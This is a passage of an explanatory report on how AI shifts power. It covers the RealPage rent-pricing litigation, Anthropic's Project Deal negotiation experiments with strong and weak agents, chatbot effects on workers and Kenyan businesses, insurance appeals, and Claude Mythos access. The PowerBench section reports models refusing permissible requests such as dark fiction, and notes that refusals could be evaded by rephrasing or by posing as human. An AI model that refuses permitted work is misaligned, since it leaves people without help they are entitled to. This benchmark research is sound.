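Dozens of tenants sued RealPage after ProPublica investigated the company in 2022. The Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024, and the government added six large landlords to its case in January 2025. It accused RealPage and the landlords of agreeing to share private data and align rents. It also accused RealPage of illegally monopolising the market for rent-setting software.

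RealPage says that landlords make their own decisions. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects". The study supports the claim of lower rents during the recession, but not in the years that followed.

In November 2025 RealPage and the government proposed a settlement. It would let the software calculate rents only from a landlord's own data and public information, according to Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*. RealPage could still train its models on competitors' private data if the data is at least 12 months old. That limit is stricter than earlier government guidance, which according to Hogan Lovells treated data more than three months old as fairly safe. RealPage would also have to accept a monitor, but Newsday reported that it would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing.

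Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust campaign group, called the settlement a "total farce" in Common Dreams, arguing that landlords can also fix prices with public data. The LRO result gives his objection some support. If LRO's users did coordinate, a ban on private data may not be enough to stop such coordination.

The tenants' own case ended in a larger settlement. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved payments of nearly $360 million. The money is for people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is right, the payments cover less than four months of the extra rent from those seven years.

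The tenants had a harder case to prove than victims of ordinary price-fixing. Courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the judge did not treat the landlords' arrangement this way, partly because they joined at different times, did not talk to one another directly and did not leave all their decisions to the algorithm. The tenants would therefore have had to show that the arrangement unreasonably harmed competition.

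Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, reached its own proposed settlement with the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. LivCor, owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The District of Columbia is still suing RealPage and several landlords, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date.

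Some cities and states have passed laws instead of relying on the courts. San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data in 2024, and Philadelphia soon passed its own ban. In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban software that coordinates rents between landlords. RealPage sued over New York's law and a similar ban in Berkeley, California, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

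### The same software for tenants

If tenants could see RealPage's data, they would know what their neighbours really pay, which buildings give discounts and where flats will soon be empty. Someone renewing a lease could use this to ask for a lower rent, or have an AI agent bargain for them.

But the software would not give tenants the landlords' advantage. If every nearby building has gone up to $2,100, it can only show a tenant that nowhere nearby is cheaper. A landlord with 100 flats can earn more by raising rents even if two flats sit empty, whereas a tenant cannot go without a home while waiting for rents to fall.

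The complaint lists 595 postcode areas, each with at least 1,000 flats, where five or fewer landlords manage more than half of the flats. In such areas, a few landlords who follow similar recommendations can move rents across a whole neighbourhood. Thousands of tenants could do the same only if they bargained as a group and were prepared to refuse an increase together. They would need a tenants' union and legal protection from eviction, which software does not provide.

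## Strong and weak AI agents bargaining in one market

When a buyer and a seller both use AI agents to bargain, the price may depend on who has the better agent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this on its own staff in December 2025. The agents traded the staff's real belongings, and in some versions of the market the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that these people got worse prices and showed little sign of noticing.

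Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Shopping agents are less dependable. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that they failed nearly half the time when Visa gave them tasks such as buying a television.

### How Project Deal worked

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent. Everyone had a $100 budget and later received it as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

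The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. They listed items, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language, and their owners could not step in.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This random assignment kept keener bargainers from choosing the better model.

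Only one market's deals were carried out, and participants learned which market it was after completing a survey. Every agent in it ran on Opus, so nobody lost real money to a stronger model. The 186 deals were worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

### What the stronger model gained

Anthropic compared how well the same person did with each model, and what the same item sold for when different models handled the sale. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

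| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Share of mean price ($20.05) | Share of median price ($12) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | | | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | 13% | 22% | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | 12% | 20% | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | | | 0.057 |

The last result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so it is unclear whether Opus makes a sale more likely. The mean price is the fairer comparison for the price gaps, because a few expensive items can raise both the mean gap and the mean price. By that measure, the weaker model cost its users about an eighth of the price.

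Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That 30% difference overstates the effect of the buyer's model because the two groups of deals involved different items.

The price gap creates no new value, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. An extra deal can benefit both sides, but there is no sign here that the stronger model increased trade overall. The four markets averaged about 196 deals each, and the real one, where everyone had Opus, had only 186. Some of the Opus users' extra deals may have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

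Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the gap was about $1 and not statistically significant. These sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. However, people chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models.

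### Why the losers did not notice

In the survey, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

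A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if a modest majority could tell the difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The survey therefore shows that the disadvantage was hard to see, but not whether some people saw it.

There are several likely reasons. Second-hand goods have no standard price, so someone who gets $38 for a broken bike cannot know that another agent could have got $65. A deal that an agent fails to close is even harder to notice. People also care about what they buy, and a well-chosen book may please them more than saving $2. Even a strong agent can choose badly. In the real market, one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

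These participants could at least compare four sets of results. An ordinary shopper would see only one.

People who do not notice a loss do not complain, switch to a better agent or call a lawyer, so the agent's provider has little reason to improve it and regulators do not hear of a problem. Tenants sued RealPage only after journalists investigated its software. Even a shopper who discovered a loss of $2.45 would struggle to find someone to blame, since the other side had merely used a better agent. *Agentic Inequality* points out that existing law is poorly suited to disadvantages that build up gradually without a single clear wrong. A consumer group could expose these losses by having different agents buy the same things.

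### Limits of the experiment

The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and some cared more about being nice than about money. One told Claude that he did not want to seem like a haggler. Companies dealing with strangers would probably push harder, which could widen the gap. But people might supervise their agents more closely when buying a car than when buying ping-pong balls.

Both models came from Anthropic, which profits if customers believe that a better model gets better deals. But the company also published results that weaken the case for that belief, including the survey. It acknowledges that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities in the first place.

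The study's biggest omission is a market in which people bargained for themselves. Haiku's users did worse than Opus's users, but without that comparison we can't tell whether they did worse than they would have alone. They may have done better, or at least saved themselves the trouble of bargaining. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic has since run a more controlled experiment, in which staff from six offices swapped books through agents. It re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports that the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared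 with 50% for guessing.

### Other tests of unequal agents

Experiments with other companies' models also find large gaps. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five models. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. The final price divides the difference between these two limits, called the surplus, between the buyer and the seller.

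| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.27 / $1.10 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 / $2.50 | 24.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 / $10.00 | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00 / $8.00 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| o3 | $2.00 / $8.00 | 47.2% | 77.0% |

Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write. The shares are averages over all opponents, and results for individual pairings varied more. Buyers using o3 kept 61.8% of the surplus against DeepSeek-V3, while buyers using Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 11.6% against o3. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, the o3 buyer would pay about $75 and the Gemini buyer about $95.

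As a seller, o3 typically opened at three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models, and then conceded enough to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer. Some weaker models agreed to deals that left them worse off than no deal. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own minimum 11.5% of the time.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and homes. When both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers got an average discount of 6.1%. Buyers with weaker models paid up to about 2% more, and the two weakest got only half the discount. Sellers with weaker models took in 9.5% less on average. Expensive homes dominate these averages, so a 2% overpayment came to about $30,000.

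In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers. If that holds in real shops, paying for a better agent will help merchants a lot and customers only a little. Project Deal found almost equal effects on the two sides, so the imbalance may come from the experiment's bargaining setup.

Weaker agents also made more basic mistakes. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. A large budget could also be a handicap, because agents with one tended to settle early, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the retail price.

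A bigger model is not always a better bargainer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a consistent link between size and performance only among Google's Gemini models. Instructions can also matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then met in over 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents did better, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Competitors who refine a prompt for a tournament may find better tactics than someone who tells Claude to "negotiate hard".

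### Better agents and more agents

Project Deal gave everyone one agent and varied only its quality. *Agentic Inequality* adds two other kinds of inequality, since some people may have no usable agent and others may have many. A company could use a thousand agents to question every supplier at once, while a customer with one equally capable agent checked three shops. The paper argues that this makes agents different from earlier technologies, because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool.

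People without an agent could be at a disadvantage when bargaining against even one. *PieArena* (2026) finds that leading models negotiate about as well as students at an elite business school. People who negotiate badly could also benefit, by having an agent bargain for them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) therefore leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequality, and suggests that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users.

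Platforms can block outside shopping agents, as Amazon does, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). A better agent also cannot remove the disadvantage buyers face when sellers have little competition. In the simulated markets of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, buyers did worse against a monopolist whichever model they used, much as tenants do when a few landlords own most of the flats nearby.

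### Whether cheaper models would close the gap

The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling, so the model that gives one side an advantage today may soon be cheap enough for everyone. *Agentic Inequality* considers whether basic agents might become good enough for most purposes, or whether companies might keep selling better planning, more tools and larger teams of agents to those who can pay.

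For a single small purchase, the cost of using a stronger agent is already a minor obstacle. At the prices in the table above, a negotiation that used 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost 18 cents with o3 and 4 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even if o3's internal reasoning tripled its output, the negotiation would cost only 34 cents. With a surplus of $40 to divide, o3's average share as a buyer is worth about $9 more than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Price is also a poor guide to quality, since GPT-4.1 cost about seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and did slightly worse as a buyer.

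Shoppers may end up with weak agents mostly because they do not know how they differ from strong ones, or because they use whatever model comes with their phone. Cheaper strong models would help only if shoppers switched to them or the makers of default agents adopted them.

Falling model prices should also reduce mistakes such as exceeding a budget, which depend on an agent's own ability. But how the surplus is divided depends on how the two agents compare. If everyone moves up one model generation each year, the buyer of the newest model can stay ahead indefinitely, unless extra bargaining skill stops helping beyond some level. Tests of newer models show no such limit yet. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which had agents buy from simulated suppliers, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%.

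The gap between strong and weak agents is likely to close first for small purchases and last for large contracts. On a $10 million deal, a 1% better price is worth $100,000, which would justify paying for many copies of the newest model. Some buyers and sellers may be unable to get the strongest model at any price if its developer gives it only to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

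Several measures could reduce the advantage of stronger agents. Governments could offer a public agent or subsidise private ones, though *Agentic Inequality* warns that relying on a single provider could weaken competition. Markets could match agents of similar ability, but a shopper with a weak agent would then have fewer sellers to choose from. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how an agent can defend its client without crushing the other side. A merchant could still choose a less scrupulous agent from another company.

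Shops could also keep fixed prices, so buyers would get the same deal whether they had the newest model, an old one or no agent. Bargaining, as Bergemann and colleagues explain, lets a seller discover how much each buyer will pay and charge accordingly.

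## AI assistants open to everyone

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the most widely accessible systems among these cases. Most people with a phone and an internet connection can use one, often for free, so this is where it should be easiest to see whether access alone makes power more equal. Who gains most varies by setting, and in one experiment the weaker users ended up worse off.

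### Who uses chatbots

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported. By late September it had 1.2 billion a week, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Few of them pay. Earlier in the year, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported just over 50 million subscribers, or about one user in 18.

Most of the world's working-age people still don't use generative AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of them used it in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, while the United States came 21st with 31.3%.

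Microsoft also compares the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with the Global South. The figures come from two Microsoft publications, *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) for 2025 and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* for 2026.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
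| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening gap, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between North and South has barely changed, because use is growing at a similar rate in both. The estimates rely on data from Microsoft's products, adjusted for the devices people use in each country, and someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one all day.

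The differences in how much people use AI are larger. In 2025 Anthropic compared each country's use of Claude with its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria did.

People need electricity, a device and an internet connection to use even a free chatbot, and nearly four billion lack these basics, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Language is also a barrier. In Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written material for training AI, fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict. This barrier can fall as models improve. Microsoft attributes part of the fast growth in AI use in Asia in early 2026 to better performance in Asian languages.

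Differences between occupations are harder to interpret. Anthropic found in January 2026 that the tasks people bring to Claude tend to need more education than those in the wider economy. This doesn't show whether educated professionals get most of the benefit, because it measures the education a task needs rather than the education of the person asking. Someone without a law degree who asks Claude to explain a contract also adds to the count of tasks that need a lot of education. The country figures also don't show whether richer people within a country use AI more than poorer people do.

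### Customer-support staff

Even if everyone used chatbots equally, some people might benefit more than others. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a large software company. The company gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The assistant monitored each customer chat and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore.

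The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with colleagues who didn't have it yet. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled workers became faster and better. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Staff with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't.

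According to the researchers, the assistant had learned from past chats, including those of the company's best workers, and passed their methods on to newcomers. This reduced experienced workers' advantage and made the staff's output more equal, although the employer may have kept most of the financial gain.

### Small businesses in Kenya

An experiment in Kenya found the opposite pattern. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 business owners an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. They surveyed the owners' revenues and profits three times before the assistant became available and four times afterwards, between May and November 2023.

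The team split the owners into weaker and stronger halves according to how their businesses had done before the experiment.

| Group | Estimated effect of the assistant | p-value | p-value corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | No clear effect | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | Under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | Possibly over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
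| Difference between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The loss for weaker businesses is therefore better established than the gain for stronger ones. That loss is relative to similar businesses without the assistant. Average profits rose during the study, so some of the weaker businesses may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk.

The weaker owners as a group were not uneducated or new to technology. The average owner in the whole sample was 26, just over half had completed college, and 36% already used ChatGPT at least once a week. Because many owners in the comparison group could already ask ChatGPT for advice, the experiment measured the effect of adding another assistant, rather than the effect of having AI at all. The results did not differ significantly by how often owners had used ChatGPT before.

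Weaker and stronger owners also asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. Otis and colleagues give the examples of cutting prices, which is generic advice that can easily lower a shop's profit, and renting out new gaming accessories, a specific idea that could raise profit in the right business. A chatbot may offer both in the same message, and the owner has to judge which one is likely to help.

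### Why the results differ

Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions would raise a shop's profit by 10% and the other half would lower it by 10%. An owner who picks a good suggestion three times out of four gains an average of 5% per suggestion followed, while an owner who picks a good one only once in four loses 5%. The same assistant widens the gap between the two owners because one of them already had better judgement.

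If every suggestion would help, some by 2% and others by 10%, even the owner who chooses badly would gain. Customer support is closer to this case. A suggested reply deals with a narrow problem that a colleague has often solved before. The worker can see within minutes whether the reply satisfied the customer, while a shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait months to find out that it was a mistake.

The two assistants also had different information. The support assistant was trained on the company's own records, while the Kenyan one had no information about a business beyond what its owner typed. Weaker owners may also be worse at explaining which facts about their business matter, but the owners asked similar questions, which suggests that this was not the main problem.

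Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. A newer model would probably give bad advice less often, which should help weaker owners most because they are the ones who follow it. Businesses could still differ in how well they put good advice into practice. For example, a chatbot might recommend a new product that only shops with savings can afford to stock.

Usage data from 2026 suggest that results still depend partly on the user. PPC Land reports that Anthropic studied a million conversations from February 2026 and found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newcomers, even after accounting for the task, the model, the country and the purpose. People may learn to use Claude well, which would give early users a lead. Alternatively, people who get poor results may stop using it, so that only the successful ones last six months. The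 finding also depends on how Anthropic measures success. For its index, Anthropic (2026) asks Claude to assess anonymised transcripts.

### Patients against health insurers

Neither experiment involved an opponent. When both sides in a dispute have AI, cheap help for the weaker side matters only if it changes what the stronger side does. American health insurance is a useful test because patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, but rarely do.

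Health insurers decide before a treatment whether to cover it (prior authorisation) and afterwards whether to pay the bill (claims review). *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorisation and 44% for claims. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that the companies used algorithms to deny care without human oversight, according to Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* (2025).

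The law often requires a medical professional to review each denial, but Mello and colleagues warn that this safeguard can be weak. If AI has already selected the evidence and written a summary, the reviewer may start with a fixed idea of the right answer. Bad decisions are also harder to challenge because fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

KFF, a health policy research group, has collected figures on denials and appeals. The table covers plans that individuals buy under the Affordable Care Act (ACA); Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the government's programme mainly for older people; and Medicaid plans for people on low incomes.

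| Plans and year | Type of decision | Denial rate | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA, 2024 | Claims | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Prior authorisation | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| ACA, 2025 | Prior authorisation | 18% | | 43% |
| Medicaid, 2025 | Prior authorisation | 14% | | 47% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Prior authorisation | 12% | | 67% |

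The first row comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and covers care from doctors and hospitals in the insurer's network. The second comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which counts partial reversals as successes. The rows for 2025 come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) and cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. The fall from 80.7% to 67% is therefore not reliable evidence that Medicare Advantage appeals have become less successful.

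In the ACA plans, patients appealed about 263,000 of 85 million denied claims, or three in a thousand. But in a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, about half of the people who reported a denial said they had appealed, according to the American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026). The survey counted people and asked about care a doctor had recommended, whereas KFF counted claims, many of which insurers reject over paperwork, such as a missing detail or a duplicate bill. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denying ACA claims concerned whether the care was medically necessary.

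Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51% of consumers were unsure whether they had a right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and another 9% believed they did not. A chatbot can explain that right, find the deadline and write the letter in a few minutes. Companies also sell tools for this purpose, and Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI* suggests these could make appeals easier to file.

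A hospital that has not been paid also has a reason to fight a denial, and Mello and colleagues describe AI tools that help hospitals and doctors pick the denials they are most likely to overturn. Selecting denials this way could leave out patients whose claims are too small to be worth a hospital's time, and these patients may benefit most from a free chatbot.

### How cheaper appeals could change an insurer's decision

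Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to deny a claim worth V dollars. A patient appeals with probability a, the appeal succeeds with probability s, and handling it costs the insurer c dollars. Compared with paying at once, the insurer's expected gain from the denial is:

Gain = V × (1 − a × s) − a × c

The next table applies this to 1,000 claims of $400 each, with a cost of $100 per appeal. The numbers are invented.

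| Share of patients who appeal | Insurer's gain if half of appeals succeed | Insurer's gain if 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $397,000 | $395,800 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $190,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 | −$20,000 |

When almost nobody appeals, the insurer gains nearly as much from bad denials as from defensible ones. As appeals increase, it gains less from both, but the gain from bad denials falls faster. If everyone appeals, the insurer loses money on denials it usually has to reverse, so it has a reason to stop making them. It can still profit from denials that are harder to overturn.

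Insurers can also use AI to cut their costs. If it reduces the cost of handling an appeal from $100 to $10, the $20,000 loss in the table becomes a $70,000 gain. Patients would then spend time on appeals and wait for treatment, but the insurer still wouldn't have enough reason to approve more care at the start. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 41% of people who had been denied prior authorisation said the denial had delayed their care, and 28% said a health problem had got worse.

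The success rate, s, could also change. The people who appeal now may have the strongest cases, so we can't conclude that 80% of all Medicare Advantage denials are wrong. If chatbots led more people with weaker cases to appeal, s would fall. Insurers might also learn to dismiss standard AI-written letters, especially if many contained invented medical references.

Mello and colleagues point out a further problem with tools that predict which appeals will succeed. These tools learn from insurers' past decisions, so if an insurer has always rejected appeals for a certain treatment, the tool will advise a hospital not to file the next one. This gives the insurer an incentive to keep rejecting them.

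The outcome of an appeal may therefore depend more on who decides it than on who writes it. The insurer usually decides the first appeal itself. In Medicare Advantage, if the insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in ACA plans or Medicaid. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that this difference may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more of their denials. In ACA plans, patients took only about 4% of failed appeals to an outside reviewer. A chatbot could raise that share, but only because the law lets patients appeal to someone other than the insurer.

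### Whether AI-written appeals work

No published study appears to have measured whether AI-written appeals succeed more often than others, or whether they lead insurers to deny less care. Mello and colleagues write that concrete evidence on the effectiveness of AI tools in insurance is scarce. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) rated the correctness and strength of the clinical reasoning in letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote for 29 kidney-care scenarios. These ratings do not show whether insurers would approve the requests.

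The share of insurance appeals that succeeded in New York rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive's report on a study of about 51,000 cases in the medical journal *JAMA*. The number of appeals also rose. Better letters could have raised the success rate, but so could worse decisions by insurers, and the study did not examine the causes.

A proper test of whether an appeal tool helps the patients who have it would offer the tool to a random half of patients who had been denied coverage and compare how many in each half got their treatment. To find out whether insurers respond by denying less often, researchers would also have to track denial rates in places or plans where many patients had started using such tools.

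### Requests that chatbots refuse

Access to a chatbot's help also depends on which requests it will help with. *PowerBench*, by Martorell and colleagues, tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests that would change who has power, such as one for help winning a licence that a competitor now holds. It also included 192 control requests that moved no power but that a cautious model might decline, such as requests for dark fiction.

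| Type of request | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Weaken someone without gaining power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models' refusal rates for the first three types followed this order. The models refused requests to take power more often than the sum of their rates for gaining power and weakening others would predict, which suggests that taking power is a separate reason for their caution. But they refused the control requests almost as often, and models that refused many requests of one type tended to refuse many of the others. Much of the difference between models may therefore reflect general caution.

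Models refused more often when more people stood to lose. They refused 13.8% of the time when a user wanted to take power from one individual and 41.3% of the time when the target was a whole society. The control requests showed no such trend.

The user's existing power mattered much less. Martorell and colleagues described some users as newcomers, some as established and some as dominant. The user's standing had no detectable effect within any single type of request. When they combined the three types of request, the odds of refusal rose by about a third with each step up in standing, but the statistical evidence was modest. A dominant company and a newcomer therefore get similar help, which doesn't offset the company's greater complementary resources.

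Models also treated nationalities differently. They were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. When nobody stood to lose, they favoured American users. Chinese and American models shared these biases. The effects were small, and refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. The team found no overall bias for or against China, although models were less willing to help Chinese users take power from China's allies or neutral countries than to help users from those countries take power from China.

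Language had little effect on average, but individual models refused much more in some languages than in others. When users asked for help gaining power at nobody's expense, models refused more often in Swahili than the average for all eight languages. Models may have refused some of these requests because they didn't understand them, but Swahili speakers would still get less help. The odds that a model refused a power-shifting request were also about twice as high when the user claimed to be an AI agent, though an agent could avoid this by posing as a human.

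These tests covered only the first reply to a single message. A user could rephrase a request, hide its purpose or split it into harmless-looking parts. The requests also did not specify a method or involve anything illegal, so the results do not show how models respond to someone planning fraud or violence. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary check on eight models suggested that reasoning lowers refusal rates. They also counted partial help as help, without measuring how useful that help was.

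A user whose request is refused can also try another chatbot. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% for the most permissive model to 35.2% for the strictest. One developer's caution therefore does little to stop a determined user as long as a more permissive model of similar ability is open to everyone.

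## Claude Mythos, a model given first to selected organisations

A developer's caution matters more when it is ahead of its rivals, because caution achieves little while rivals offer similar models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. By the end of June the US government was also deciding who could use the most capable models.

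### Whom Anthropic chose

The programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April with eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists nine technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, all of them American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups working on open-source software security.

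On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many worked in industries that were mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic made the decision to expand itself, after consulting the US government and others.

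This criterion favours large suppliers. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it cannot use Mythos to check the software its own staff wrote. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, but it had chosen about 200. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that major companies and governments around the world were clamouring for access because they wanted to know what attackers would soon be able to do.

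### Why defenders would go first

A model that helps a company find a flaw in its program can help a thief find the same flaw. If both get the model on the same day, the thief has an advantage, because an attack can begin as soon as it works, while the company has to confirm the flaw, write and release a patch (a correction to the code), and wait for every user to install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as "differential access" because defenders get the model before other people do.

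A head start of this kind works only under certain conditions:

- No rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards before the repairs are done. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.
- The chosen organisations do not leak the model or misuse it.
- Defenders find most of the flaws that attackers would have found. If a program has an almost endless supply of them, repairing a thousand may barely slow an attacker down.
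- People repair flaws about as fast as the model finds them, and users install the repairs.

By late May the last condition was plainly not being met.

### What the partners found and repaired

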